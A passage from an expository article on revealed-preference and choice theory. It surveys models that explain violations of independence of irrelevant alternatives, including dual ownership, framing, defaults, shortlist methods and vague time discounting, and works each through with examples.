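Passing this test is not evidence that someone has several orderings. Petralia shows that every choice function allowed by linear salience also fits a model of limited attention by Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, in which the chooser has a single ordering but overlooks some alternatives. The model's only restriction is that removing an overlooked item does not change which items the chooser notices. On this account, Luce and Raiffa's customer always prefers steak but fails to notice it unless frog's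 legs are also on the menu. This explanation is strange, but his choices can't rule it out. Limited attention is also much harder to refute than linear salience. *Limited attention and models of choice* (2025) points out that it can explain any choices among three items and more than a third of the choice functions on four.

Petralia notes that a model of temptation and a model of reference points allow exactly the same choice functions, so even the psychological explanation based on salience is optional.

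### Moody choices

If the salience order doesn't have to compare every pair of items, the model can explain any choice. We only need to assume that no item is more salient than any other and give each item an ordering that ranks it first.

As with r(c), one can ask how many different orderings an explanation needs. Here it can need as many as N, the number of alternatives, because only an item on the menu can supply the ordering. The proof that N − 1 orderings are always enough does not work, since it sometimes uses the ordering of an item not on the menu.

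Petralia calls a choice function moody if every item needs its own ordering. Petralia, Alfio Giarlotta and Stephen Watson constructed one on 39 items. The chooser ranks the items and takes the worst of any two, the best of any three, the second worst of any four, the second best of any five, and the worst of any six. The three know of no smaller example, but they prove that the share of choice functions that are moody approaches 100 percent as the number of items grows.

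### One owner for small menus, another for large ones

In *Choice via Dual Ownership*, Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026) fix the number of preferences at two and study different rules for dividing the menus between them. They call the preference that governs a menu its owner. The owners can be two people, such as a parent and a child, or two motives in one person. Under every rule, a reversal shows that the two menus have different owners, because a single owner's choices would satisfy IIA.

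Under monotone ownership, if adding items to a menu changes its owner, adding more items never changes it back. One owner therefore has the small menus and the other has the large ones, though the size at which the owner changes can vary with the items in the menu.

Bhardwaj and LiCalzi prove that monotone ownership can explain a choice function if and only if it satisfies a condition they call Weak-α. In any chain of menus where each contains the one before, Weak-α allows at most one break in consistency, or reversal, so if A and a larger menu form a reversal, no two menus within A may form another. The condition is necessary because a second reversal would require ownership to change back.

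Suppose a child chooses dessert when there are two options, and a parent chooses when there are more. The child's ordering, from best to worst, is ice cream, cake, yoghurt, fruit, and the parent's is the reverse. An observer who sees only the choices would record the following.

| Menu | Choice | Owner under a monotone rule |
|---|---|---|
| ice cream, cake | ice cream | either |
| ice cream, yoghurt | ice cream | child |
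| ice cream, fruit | ice cream | child |
| cake, yoghurt | cake | child |
| cake, fruit | cake | child |
| yoghurt, fruit | yoghurt | child |
| ice cream, cake, yoghurt | yoghurt | parent |
| ice cream, cake, fruit | fruit | parent |
| ice cream, yoghurt, fruit | fruit | parent |
| cake, yoghurt, fruit | fruit | parent |
| all four | fruit | parent |

The reversals determine the owner of every menu but one. For example, the child must own the menu of ice cream and fruit, because the choice changes to fruit when yoghurt is added. The menu of ice cream and cake is not part of any reversal, so it could belong to either.

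The choices also reveal most of both rankings. The child ranks yoghurt third and fruit last, while the parent ranks fruit first and yoghurt second. But we can't tell how the parent ranks ice cream against cake, since the parent always has something better to choose. We can't be sure how the child ranks them either, because the parent may be the one choosing from the only menu that would show it.

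If we change one choice, so that the family takes yoghurt when all four desserts are available, no monotone rule can explain the choices. Along the chain that starts with ice cream and fruit, then adds yoghurt, then cake, the family now chooses ice cream, fruit and yoghurt in turn. Both steps are reversals. The first moves ownership from one person to the other, and the second would have to move it back, which a monotone rule does not allow.

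Two orderings can still explain all eleven choices if no rule restricts when each one applies. One ordering is yoghurt, ice cream, cake, fruit, and the other is fruit, ice cream, cake, yoghurt. The changed choice therefore refutes the restriction on when each ordering applies.

### One owner for all pairs

Under simple ownership, one of two orderings governs every menu of two items, and either ordering can govern any larger menu. Suppose someone chooses x from a larger menu but rejects it in a pairwise choice against something else on that menu. The ordering for pairs can't explain this, so the other ordering must rank x above everything else on the larger menu. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi prove that simple ownership can explain the choices if and only if the pairwise choices contain no cycles of three and chaining such inferences together never ranks each of two items above the other.

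The original dessert choices pass this test. The changed ones fail because the parent ranks fruit above yoghurt when choosing from ice cream, yoghurt and fruit, but yoghurt above fruit in the changed choice from all four desserts.

The data always determine the full ordering for pairs. In the dessert example, they show that the child prefers ice cream to cake, which could not be inferred under the monotone rule. The other ordering is known only where chained inferences determine it, so the parent's ranking of ice cream and cake remains unknown.

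### How much each rule excludes

The table gives the number of choice functions each model allows when the observer sees a choice from every menu.

| Model | Three alternatives | Four alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| no restriction | 24 | 20,736 |
| two orderings, no rule | 24 | 17,664 |
| limited attention | 24 | 7,776 |
| monotone ownership | 24 | 2,808 |
| simple ownership | 18 | 2,616 |
| linear salience | 18 | 960 |
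| one ordering | 6 | 24 |

The form of the rule can matter more than the number of orderings. With four alternatives, two orderings without a rule can explain 85 percent of all choice functions, while either ownership rule allows fewer than 14 percent. Linear salience allows even fewer, although it can use three different orderings.

Three alternatives are too few to test monotone ownership, because a chain with two reversals needs menus of two, three and four items. The model is also permissive because Bhardwaj and LiCalzi don't require the small-menu owner to have a transitive ranking, so that owner's choices from pairs can form a cycle, as in one version of the restaurant story. Simple ownership excludes such cycles. Linear salience allows them, but it excludes choosing an item from all three if it loses to each of the other two in pairs.

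The models also fail on different data. The original dessert choices fit both ownership rules but not linear salience. Adding cake to ice cream and fruit creates a reversal, and so does adding ice cream to cake and fruit, so cake and ice cream would each have to be more salient than the other. The second-cheapest-wine rule fits linear salience for a list of any length, but it violates Weak-α with as few as four wines. When the list has only the two most expensive wines, the diner picks the more expensive one. Adding the third and then the fourth most expensive wine shifts the choice to a cheaper wine each time, which makes two reversals in a row.

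### Ownership by consensus

The third rule uses the two orderings themselves to determine which one applies to each menu. It takes the top item on the menu from each ordering and chooses the one with the higher rank in the other ordering, counting only the available items. If the two items have the same rank, the rule chooses both.

Suppose a couple is looking for a flat, and one partner ranks flats by size and the other by price. A large flat and a small, cheap one are available. Each partner puts the other's favourite last, so the result is a tie. Then a third flat becomes available, slightly smaller than the large one and slightly more expensive. The first partner now ranks the three as large, new, small, and the second ranks them as small, large, new. The large flat is now second in the price ranking, while the small flat is still last in the size ranking, so the couple takes the large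 flat. This is the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is worse than an existing one in every respect makes the existing one more likely to be chosen.

Bhardwaj and LiCalzi characterize the rule with seven axioms. One describes the attraction effect. If both orderings rank a new item below a chosen item, only the chosen items that both orderings rank above the new one stay chosen. Other axioms exclude compromises. When the two orderings are exact opposites, the rule selects only the two extremes, so explaining the choices of Kalai and colleagues' median voter, who seems to balance two opposite orderings, requires a different kind of model. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi mention a bargaining rule studied by De Clippel and Eliaz, which picks the item whose worse rank in the two orderings is highest. With opposite orderings and an odd number of candidates, that item is the median, although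 neither ordering puts it first.

The consensus rule often identifies both orderings completely, apart from which owner has which. The exception is when the alternatives fall into groups and both owners rank everything in one group above everything in the next. Suppose two partners both prefer any city flat to any suburban flat but disagree within each group. Their choices reveal both disagreements, but not whether the partner who prefers the larger city flat also prefers the larger suburban one, because suburban flats don't affect the choice when a city flat is available. If the owners disagree within m groups, 2^(m−1) pairs of orderings fit the choices equally well.

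## Observable frames that select the ordering

Under the rules in the previous section, the menu alone determines which ordering applies. But people also choose differently from the same menu when some other feature of the situation changes. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) call such a feature a frame if an observer can record it and it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives. Examples are the order of candidates on a ballot, the option that an online shop preselects, and a picture of a casino table on the cover of a holiday catalogue. For a language model, the wording of the prompt could be a frame.

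The data are pairs of a menu A and a frame f, and an extended choice function picks one item c(A, f) from A for every pair. In the central case, each frame has its own ordering, and c(A, f) is the best item in A according to f's ordering.

### The test within a frame

A frame's ordering stays the same when the menu changes, so choices within each frame must satisfy IIA. If the observer sees the choice from every menu in every frame, IIA within each frame is also sufficient for an ordering to explain that frame's choices, as it is in the single-ordering model.

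Suppose a canteen serves soup, salad and curry, and plays either quiet or loud music. A customer makes these choices.

| Menu | Quiet music | Loud music |
|---|---|---|
| soup, salad | salad | soup |
| soup, curry | soup | curry |
| salad, curry | salad | curry |
| all three | salad | curry |

The customer passes the test. The ordering for quiet music is salad, soup, curry, and the ordering for loud music is the reverse.

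Suppose that, when the music is quiet, the customer instead takes soup from the full menu but still takes salad when the only other dish is soup. This reversal within a single frame refutes the claim that each kind of music has its own ordering.

An observer who did not record the music could not have refuted anything with the eight altered choices. Two orderings, curry over salad over soup and soup over salad over curry, explain all eight if the customer may switch between them at any time. For instance, the first explains why the customer once took salad over soup, and the second explains why the customer took soup from the full menu.

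Each additional frame allows another ordering but also adds another test of IIA. Someone who chooses at random from three dishes satisfies IIA in one frame with probability 1/4 and in both frames with probability 1/16. With four dishes, the probability is 1/864 for each frame.

### What remains when nobody records the frame

An observer who knows that frames matter but can't see them can still collect everything that the person ever chooses from each menu. Salant and Rubinstein define the induced correspondence as

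C_c(A) = {x : c(A, f) = x for some frame f}.

If frames may affect choice in any way, then for every possible choice correspondence there is an extended choice function that produces it, so no observed correspondence can refute the model.

If each frame has an ordering, a single ranking can sometimes produce the same correspondence. Let x rank above y when the person chooses x over y in every frame. This ranking may be incomplete, since the person may choose x over y in some frames and y over x in others. Salant and Rubinstein prove that the ranking is transitive and C_c(A) consists of exactly the items that nothing else in A outranks if and only if one condition holds. If the person chooses x from A in some frame and from B in some frame, they must also choose x from A and B combined in some frame.

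The original canteen choices violate this condition. The customer takes soup over salad when the music is loud and soup over curry when it is quiet, but never takes soup from the full menu. Salant and Rubinstein describe the same pattern in someone who picks the best item in a good mood and the worst in a bad one. The choices are orderly once we know the frame, but no single ranking can describe them without that information.

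A complete ranking, with ties allowed, requires a stronger condition. If the person chooses x from A in some frame and y from B in some frame, and y is also in A, there must be a frame in which the person chooses x from A and B combined. Suppose a customer values three phone plans at 1, 2 and 3, and adds 1.5 to the value of whichever is the default. The customer keeps plan 1 over plan 2, and keeps plan 2 over plan 3, but leaves plan 1 for plan 3, because 3 is more than 2.5. These choices satisfy the weaker condition, with a ranking that puts plan 3 above plan 1 and leaves the other pairs unranked. They violate the stronger condition because a complete ranking would have to treat plans 1 and 2 as tied, and plans 2 and 3 as tied, so plans 1 and 3 would be tied too.

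Even a complete ranking may reveal nothing about a person's values. If a shopper multiplies the value of each product by the number of advertisements for it, enough advertising can make the shopper choose any product. Every product in any menu A then belongs to C_c(A), so the ranking ties all products, although the shopper has definite values for them.

Another of Salant and Rubinstein's examples shows how much an observer can learn by recording the frame, even when frames do not select orderings. A person looks at only the first n items in a fixed attention ranking and takes the best of those according to a preference ranking. Suppose the attention ranking is x, y, z and the preference ranking is the reverse. With n = 2, the person chooses y from all three but z from y and z, which violates IIA within a frame. An observer who knows n can still recover both rankings from choices between pairs,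 because choices with n = 1 reveal the attention ranking and choices with n = 2 reveal the preferences. Without knowing n, the observer learns only where the two rankings agree and can't tell which ranking is which.

### Order of presentation

Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, study the case where the frame is the order in which the person encounters the alternatives. Their version of IIA requires that the choice from a list stay the same when an unchosen item is deleted and the remaining items keep their order.

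This condition tightly limits how the ordering can vary with the order of presentation, because a short list can come from many longer ones, and the person must choose the same item from it each time. Rubinstein and Salant prove that the person must have one ranking, possibly with ties, and use the order of presentation only to break the ties. Within each group of tied items, the person always takes the first or always takes the last.

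Choices from pairs are enough to find this ranking. If someone chooses a over b in both orders, a ranks higher. If the person takes whichever comes first in both orders, or whichever comes last, the two are tied and position breaks the tie. Of the 46,656 ways to choose from all lists of two or three items drawn from a set of three, only 20 satisfy the condition.

Satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon described in 1955, is one rule that passes. A satisficer takes the first item that is good enough, or the last item on the list if none is. The good-enough items are tied, and the first of them wins. The other items are also tied, and the last of them wins. A satisficer may value one good-enough item much more than another even though they are tied, so a planner who cares about the outcome should put the better one earlier.

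Other plausible rules fail. Suppose a shopper always picks the wine whose price is furthest from that of the first wine listed. From wines listed at £5, £15 and £9, the shopper picks the £15 bottle. If the shop removes the £5 bottle, the list starts at £15 and the shopper picks the £9 one. If the frame is the order of the whole list, the shopper's preference between the £15 and £9 bottles has reversed. If the frame is instead the identity of the first wine, removing the £5 bottle changes the frame, so there is no reversal. When the £5 bottle is first, the ordering is £15, £9, £5.

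A small survey by Rubinstein and Salant suggests another way choices could violate IIA, even with the order held fixed. They asked students to imagine editing a law journal with seven acceptable papers, room for one, and time to read three. Of the 131 who answered, 39 percent would read the first three and 19 percent the first, fourth and seventh, while only 14 percent of all respondents would read the fifth. If people also favour the middle of longer lists, adding two papers at the end would put the fifth in the middle and make them more likely to read and choose it. The survey did not include a longer list.

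### Defaults and endowments

The frame can also be a default or something the person already owns. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) cites a 1989 experiment by Knetsch with two goods. About half of the participants who started with neither good chose the first, but about 90 percent of those who started with the first good kept it.

In this setting the default is always on the menu, so the observer never sees a choice between two other items alone. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior*, nevertheless prove that choices satisfy WARP within each default if and only if each default has one complete ordering, with ties allowed, that explains the choices made under it. The data do not determine how an ordering ranks the items below its default, because the person can always keep the default instead.

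The test does not restrict how the orderings for different defaults are related. A person could choose y when the default is x, and x when the default is y. If each choice becomes the next default, this person switches between x and y forever without failing the test.

Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, proposed a model in which one utility function U connects the orderings, and their later article generalizes the model. With no default, the person maximizes U. A default x restricts attention to a set Q(x), which contains x and the items the person is willing to give up x for. The person then takes the item with the highest U among those on the menu that are also in Q(x). The ordering for default x therefore ranks the items in Q(x) by U and puts everything else below them. Any two defaults give the same ranking of the items that neither excludes, and a series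 of moves can't lead in a circle, because no move lowers U.

Suppose a worker refuses any pay cut of more than £2,000, and otherwise cares most about holiday.

| Job | Salary | Days of holiday |
|---|---|---|
| A | £30,000 | 20 |
| B | £29,000 | 30 |
| C | £27,500 | 40 |

The worker's U ranks C first, then B, then A. When all three jobs are available, a worker in job A moves to B because C involves too large a cut. A worker who starts in B moves to C.

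Masatlioglu and Ok also characterize a stricter version, in which the person has several criteria and leaves the default only for something at least as good on all of them. A worker who won't accept a pay cut would then stay in job A, since both alternatives pay less.

In both versions, a default can affect the choice between two other items only by excluding one of them. Masatlioglu and Ok acknowledge that this may be too restrictive. For example, someone who works in New York might be willing to leave for either of two offers, but the current job might still affect how they compare the two.

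### An experiment on consistency within a frame

Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu (2016), in *Limited Attention and Status Quo Bias*, tested whether people are consistent when the default stays the same. Subjects chose between lotteries for real money. Each round had two stages, and the lottery a subject picked in the first became the default in the second. In one round, the second stage offered the default and one serious alternative. In another, it offered the same two lotteries and 18 more, each clearly worse than one of those two. Someone with one ordering for this default should make the same choice both times.

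| Choices with the default held fixed | Subjects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| same choice from both menus | 39 | 59% |
| alternative from the small menu, default from the large | 19 | 29% |
| default from the small menu, alternative from the large | 4 | 6% |
| one of the clearly worse lotteries from the large menu | 4 | 6% |

Random switching between the two serious options should produce reversals about equally often in both directions, but Dean and colleagues reject equal frequencies at the 1 percent level. Random clicking is also an unlikely explanation, because it would usually have landed on one of the 18 worse lotteries, which only four subjects chose.

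Dean and colleagues conclude that people overlook alternatives when the menu is large but always notice the default. Their model therefore adds limited attention to Masatlioglu and Ok's set Q(x). A second experiment shows that attention to the default can't be the whole explanation. Subjects chose among a certain $6, a mildly risky lottery and a much riskier one. Only 4 of 23 chose the riskiest option when there was no default, but 16 of 32 did when the mildly risky lottery was the default. A default that only drew attention to itself could not make a different option more popular.

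The default seems to change how people rank the other options, but one ordering per default is too simple to explain the choices of about a third of these subjects.

### Deriving the orderings from properties

An observer who has only a list of orderings, one for each frame, cannot predict choices in a new frame or choices involving an item that the observer has never seen the person choose or reject. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, address this by deriving the orderings from the properties of the options. They define a context as a menu together with any frame. They describe a person by a function M, where M(K) is the set of properties that matter to the person in context K, and by one ranking of bundles of properties that applies in every context. The person sees each option as the bundle of properties in M(K) that it has, and chooses the option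 with the highest-ranked bundle.

Their character William chooses fruit at a dinner party. He likes large fruit but thinks it impolite to take the last of any kind. When no chocolate-covered fruit is available, both size and politeness matter to him. When there is some, the smell of chocolate makes him forget his manners, and only size matters. His ranking of bundles puts every polite choice above every impolite one, and larger fruit above smaller within each group.

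William is offered two small apples and a big banana, and he takes an apple because the banana is the last one. If the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear, William takes the banana. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but his ranking of bundles has not changed.

Now suppose the basket contains two small plums and a big mango, and nobody has seen William choose either fruit before. An ordering of apples, bananas and pears can't rank them. But the bundles of properties are the same as in the first basket, so Dietrich and List's account predicts a plum. If the basket also contains a small chocolate-covered fig, the account predicts the mango.

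Dietrich and List define three ways to predict, each covering more contexts than the last and needing a stronger assumption:

- The cautious method applies only to contexts that offer exactly the same bundles as some observed context, counting every property the analyst has recorded. It is accurate if some account of this kind explains all of the person's choices, including those not yet observed.
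- The semi-courageous method ignores differences in properties of the options that don't matter to the person, such as the colour of the fruit. It is accurate if the account that fits the observed choices extends to the new ones.
- The courageous method also ignores features of the context that have never affected what matters to the person, such as the weather. It is accurate if, in addition, no new feature of the context starts to have an effect.

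These theorems prove that predictions would be right under certain assumptions, but they don't establish whether those assumptions hold for real people. The assumptions are more likely to hold if the observed contexts are varied. For example, if William had never been near chocolate, his past choices could not have revealed its effect.

William's choices also fit more than one account of his motives. Dietrich and List prove that any account in which the context changes which properties matter to a person has an equivalent in which the same properties always matter. William might always care about size, politeness and the presence of chocolate, but rank bundles that include chocolate without regard to politeness. The two accounts fit the same choices but can lead to different predictions in new contexts.

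### Whether freely chosen frames can explain anything

An analyst who may define the frames after seeing the choices can explain any behaviour. In the altered canteen example, the analyst could note that the customer chose salad over soup on a sunny day and took soup from the full menu on a cloudy day. If the analyst treats quiet music on a sunny day and quiet music on a cloudy day as separate frames, the reversal disappears. In the extreme case, every occasion is its own frame. Dietrich and List show that their own account has the same weakness, since their conditions exclude no choices if the analyst may use properties such as "being this option in this context".

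They reply that every scientific theory depends on auxiliary assumptions, and that the theory of a single ordering can also fit any behaviour if the analyst describes the alternatives in enough detail. This is correct, but it only shows that both theories have the problem.

Salant and Rubinstein restrict what can count as a frame. When a matchmaker chooses husbands for different women from the same group of men, the woman is not a frame, because the same man matched with a different woman is a different outcome. This restriction prevents analysts from treating a sensible response to new facts as a framing effect. The weather can still count as a frame for choosing soup, since it is as irrelevant to the soup's merits as the music is.

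Evidence other than choices can help decide which frames are real. Dean and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Geng, who tracked what subjects looked at and found that they were more likely to look at the default and to look at it for longer. Theorists can also restrict how the orderings for different frames are related, as Masatlioglu and Ok do. In *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), for example, the frame is the set of options that someone highlights, and highlighting an option can only improve its position in the ranking.

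The best reply is to settle the definition of the frames before collecting new choices, with several menus in each frame. If music and weather both count, there are four frames with four menus each, and someone who chose at random would have a 1 in 256 chance of passing. If the weather has no effect on the altered customer, the same reversal will appear on both sunny and cloudy days with quiet music.

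## Two criteria applied in a fixed order

In the explanations so far, choices reverse because the chooser switches to a different ordering when the menu or the frame changes. Manzini and Mariotti showed that a chooser can violate IIA without switching orderings. In their rational shortlist method, the chooser applies the same two criteria, in the same order, to every menu, using the first to remove some alternatives and the second to pick one from those left.

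A criterion can be much less than an ordering. It is a list of statements of the form "x beats y", and the only requirement is that no two items beat each other. It can leave some pairs uncompared, and it need not be transitive. Let max(A, P) be the set of items on menu A that nothing else on A beats according to criterion P. A choice function c is a rational shortlist method if there are two criteria, P1 and P2, such that for every menu A

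{c(A)} = max(max(A, P1), P2).

### The arbitrator

Manzini and Mariotti's main example is an arbitrator who must choose one of three allocations, a, b and c. The arbitrator first applies the Pareto criterion, which removes an allocation if another one on the menu is better for someone and worse for nobody. If more than one remains, the arbitrator picks the fairest. Suppose the allocations divide money between two people, and a smaller gap between their amounts is fairer.

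| Allocation | First person | Second person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | £40 | £40 | £0 |
| b | £30 | £70 | £40 |
| c | £100 | £50 | £50 |

Both people get more under c than under a, so c Pareto-dominates a. The Pareto criterion can't compare b with either of the others, because in each case one person gains and the other loses. Fairness ranks a first, b second and c third.

| Menu | Removed by the Pareto criterion | Choice |
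|---|---|---|
| a, b | nothing | a |
| b, c | nothing | b |
| a, c | a | c |
| a, b, c | a | b |

The arbitrator chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. These choices form a pairwise cycle, even though both criteria are transitive, because fairness decides two of the pairs and the Pareto criterion decides the third. The arbitrator also violates IIA by choosing a from a and b alone but b from the full menu. Adding c changes the choice because c removes a, even though c itself is not chosen.

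The order of the criteria matters. If the arbitrator applied fairness first, only one allocation would ever be left, so the Pareto criterion would never eliminate anything and a single ordering would explain every choice. Choosing from a shortlist can differ from ordinary maximization only if the first criterion leaves some pairs uncompared.

It also matters that the first criterion compares items with each other. Suppose an investor drops risky portfolios and then picks the remaining one with the highest expected return. If "risky" means above a fixed level of risk, a single ordering explains the choices, with the acceptable portfolios ranked by return and the others below them. If the investor instead drops any portfolio that is much riskier than another on offer, a portfolio can be dropped from one menu but not from another, and the choices can form a cycle.

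### The test for a shortlist

Manzini and Mariotti prove that a choice function is a rational shortlist method if and only if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Expansion:** if the chooser takes x from each of two menus, they also take x from the menu that combines them.
- **Weak WARP:** if the chooser takes x over y when only those two are available, and also takes x from some larger menu that contains y, they never take y from a menu in between. A menu in between contains both x and y, and everything on it is also on the larger menu.

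In the working-paper version, Manzini and Mariotti called the second condition WARP*. *Choice by Rejection* (2021) describes it as one of the best-known weakenings of WARP. The condition allows a larger menu to contain a reason to reject x in favour of y, but if the larger menu contains no such reason, no smaller part of it can contain one either.

Both conditions follow from the method. For Expansion, suppose the chooser takes x from S and from T. Nothing on either menu beats x by the first criterion, so x survives the first round on the combined menu. Any other item that survives that round would also survive it on the smaller menu it came from, because that menu has no additional items that could eliminate it. Since the chooser took x from that smaller menu, the other item doesn't beat x by the second criterion. So x survives both rounds on the combined menu, and since the method leaves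 only one item, the chooser takes x.

Suppose the chooser takes x over y in a pair, and also takes x from a larger menu S that contains y. Weak WARP requires that the chooser then never take y from a menu that contains both x and y and has only items from S. Because the chooser takes x in the pair, one of the two criteria must rank x above y. If the first does, x removes y in the first round. If only the second does, x removes y in the second round, if y is still there. x always reaches that round because the chooser takes it from S, which means that no item in S beats it by the first criterion.

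Neither condition is enough on its own. In one version of Luce and Raiffa's example, the customer chooses chicken over steak and chicken over frog's legs, but steak from the full menu. This violates Expansion, which requires him to choose chicken from the full menu because he chooses it from both pairs that make up that menu. But his choices satisfy Weak WARP, as any choices among three items do, because no menu lies strictly between a pair and the full set.

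A violation of Weak WARP therefore needs at least four items. Manzini and Mariotti give an example that satisfies Expansion, shown here with dishes in place of their letters.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| steak, fish | steak |
| steak, mushroom pizza | steak |
| steak, ham pizza | ham pizza |
| fish, mushroom pizza | mushroom pizza |
| fish, ham pizza | fish |
| mushroom pizza, ham pizza | mushroom pizza |
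| steak, fish, mushroom pizza | steak |
| steak, fish, ham pizza | fish |
| steak, mushroom pizza, ham pizza | steak |
| fish, mushroom pizza, ham pizza | mushroom pizza |
| all four | steak |

This customer chooses steak when the menu is steak and fish, and also when it has all four dishes, but chooses fish when the menu is steak, fish and ham pizza. It looks as if the ham pizza removes steak, unless the mushroom pizza removes the ham pizza first. Two criteria can't represent this, because all the removals in a round happen at once. If the ham pizza beat steak by the first criterion, it would remove steak from the full menu too, even if the mushroom pizza removed the ham pizza in the same round. A list of three criteria can explain these choices.

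With three alternatives, 12 of the 24 choice functions satisfy both Weak WARP and Expansion. Weak WARP excludes none, and Expansion excludes the 12 that violate Always Chosen. With four alternatives, only 264 of the 20,736 choice functions satisfy both conditions, or about 1.3 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for linear salience.

### Recovering the criteria from the choices

To prove that the two conditions are sufficient, Manzini and Mariotti construct a pair of criteria directly from the choices:

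- x beats y by the first criterion if the chooser never takes y from a menu that contains x.
- x beats y by the second criterion if the chooser takes x from the pair {x, y}.

To see why this works, suppose the chooser takes x from S. Nothing on S beats x by the first criterion, since the chooser took x with all of those items present. If an item that loses to x in a pair is still there in the second round, x removes it. The first criterion therefore has to remove any item z on S that the chooser takes over x in a pair.

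Suppose the first criterion did not remove z. Then for every other item y on S, there would be some menu containing y from which the chooser takes z. By Expansion, the chooser would take z from the combination of these menus, which contains everything on S. The chooser also takes z from the pair {x, z}, which S contains. By Weak WARP, the chooser could then not take x from S, which contradicts the assumption that the chooser does.

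Under this construction, c beats a by the first criterion because the arbitrator takes a only from {a, b}, and so never when c is present. Similarly, b beats c because the arbitrator takes c only from {a, c}, and so never when b is present. The first criterion ranks no other pair, because the arbitrator takes a when b is present, b when a and c are both present, and c when a is present. The second criterion repeats the arbitrator's choices from pairs, so a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a.

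These criteria reproduce all four choices. On the full menu, for example, c removes a and b removes c, so only b is left. But they aren't the criteria the arbitrator used. The constructed first criterion isn't transitive, since b beats c and c beats a but b doesn't beat a, and the second is a cycle. The construction shows that some pair of criteria fits the choices, which is enough for the proof, but it doesn't identify the arbitrator's reasons.

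The choices do determine some of those reasons. In the working paper, Manzini and Mariotti explain how to find the parts that every explanation must share. The arbitrator takes b from the full menu, so a can't beat b by the first criterion. But the arbitrator takes a over b in a pair, so a must beat b by the second. Something must therefore remove a from the full menu in the first round, and only c can, because a wins the pair against b. So every explanation has c beating a by the first criterion and a beating b by the second. The observer can assign "b beats c" to either criterion.

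If both criteria are transitive, the arbitrator's choices determine everything else. If b beat c by the first criterion, b would also beat a by it, since c beats a, and the arbitrator could not choose a over b. So b must beat c by the second criterion, and because a beats b by that criterion, a must also beat c by it. The result is the Pareto criterion followed by fairness. An observer could infer that the arbitrator considers a fairer than c without seeing the arbitrator choose a over c.

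Horan (2016), in *A Simple Model of Two-Stage Choice*, studies shortlists with two transitive criteria. Au and Kawai (2011), in *Sequentially rationalizable choice with transitive rationales*, use a transitive first criterion and an ordinary preference as the second, and find that choices can still be cyclic. Dutta and Horan (2015), in *Inferring Rationales from Choice*, study how much can be inferred from the data without such assumptions.

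All of this assumes that the observer has seen a choice from every menu. For incomplete data, Manzini and Mariotti combine their two conditions into one. Suppose the chooser takes x over y in a pair and also takes x from each of several menus. Then the chooser must not take y from any menu that contains both x and y and whose items each appear in at least one of those menus.

Manzini and Mariotti state that this test is correct for any collection of menus, but it can fail when choices from pairs are missing. Suppose an observer has seen someone take x from {x, y, z}, x from {x, v, w}, and v from all five items. No shortlist can produce these choices, because they violate Expansion. But the merged condition applies only after a choice from a pair has been observed, so it doesn't rule them out. If the data include a choice from every pair, the original proof holds and the test is correct. Otherwise,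 a computer can search for the two criteria directly, as the constraint-solver program in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) does.

### Why a shortlist can't reject an item that wins every pair

Suppose a chooser picks x over each other item on a menu when offered just those two. Nothing on the menu can beat x by the first criterion, because x would then have lost that pair. So x survives the first round. If a rival also survives, the first criterion doesn't separate it from x, so x must have won that pair by the second criterion. x therefore beats the rival again in the second round, and the chooser takes x. The same argument holds with more than two criteria.

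A cycle is possible because every item in it loses to another, as each of the arbitrator's allocations does. The arbitrator's choice from the full menu depends on which of these losses comes in the first round.

Of Manzini and Mariotti's two basic faults, a shortlist can produce pairwise cycles but can't violate Always Chosen. Any violation of IIA involves at least one of these faults, so a person who uses a shortlist and violates IIA must have a cycle somewhere in their choices from pairs. If someone's choices from pairs fit one ordering, then a single choice from a larger menu that departs from that ordering refutes the model.

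The diner who orders the second-cheapest wine fails in this way. The second-cheapest of two wines is the more expensive one, so the diner chooses the most expensive wine from every pair that includes it, but not from a list of three. Kalai and colleagues' median voter and Sen's guest at the tea party fail too.

The version of Luce and Raiffa's customer whose choices form a cycle passes the test. If chicken is a, steak is b and frog's legs are c, he chooses as the arbitrator does, including b from the full menu. A shortlist that drops chicken whenever frog's legs are available explains his choices, though the first criterion is less obvious for a diner than for an arbitrator.

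### Choosing between dates

The standard economic model of choice over time is exponential discounting, which values a sum x received after t years at xδ^t, where δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Someone who discounts this way and prefers a smaller, earlier sum to a larger, later one will still prefer it if both sums arrive a year later, because the delay multiplies both values by δ. In experiments, many people switch to the larger sum when both dates are far enough away, which economists call preference reversal.

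In *A Vague Theory of Choice over Time* (2005), Manzini and Mariotti suggest that people find it harder to tell distant outcomes apart. Someone may clearly prefer €1,000 now to €1,100 in a year, but hesitate between €1,000 in ten years and €1,100 in eleven. In their model, a person first compares the options' discounted values and chooses the higher one only if the difference exceeds a threshold σ. Otherwise, the person takes the larger sum, or the earlier one if the sums are equal.

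Suppose δ is 0.7, the threshold is £1.50, and the person chooses between £9 and £10, with the £10 always arriving a year later.

| When the £9 arrives | Discounted value of £9 | Discounted value of £10 | Difference | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| now | £9.00 | £7.00 | £2.00 | £9 |
| in one year | £6.30 | £4.90 | £1.40 | £10 |
| in two years | £4.41 | £3.43 | £0.98 | £10 |

The discounting is exponential throughout. The reversal occurs because delay shrinks the difference between the two values while the threshold stays the same.

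The same person can also choose in a cycle. Let the options be £8 in one year, £9 in two and £10 in three, with discounted values of £5.60, £4.41 and £3.43. The person takes £10 over £9 and £9 over £8, because in both pairs the discounted values differ by less than the threshold and the larger sum wins. But the person takes £8 over £10, because its discounted value is £2.17 higher, which is above the threshold. When all three are available, the person rules out £10 in the first round because of £8, then takes £9 as the larger remaining sum. This is the arbitrator's pattern, with £10 as a, £9 as b and £8 as c.

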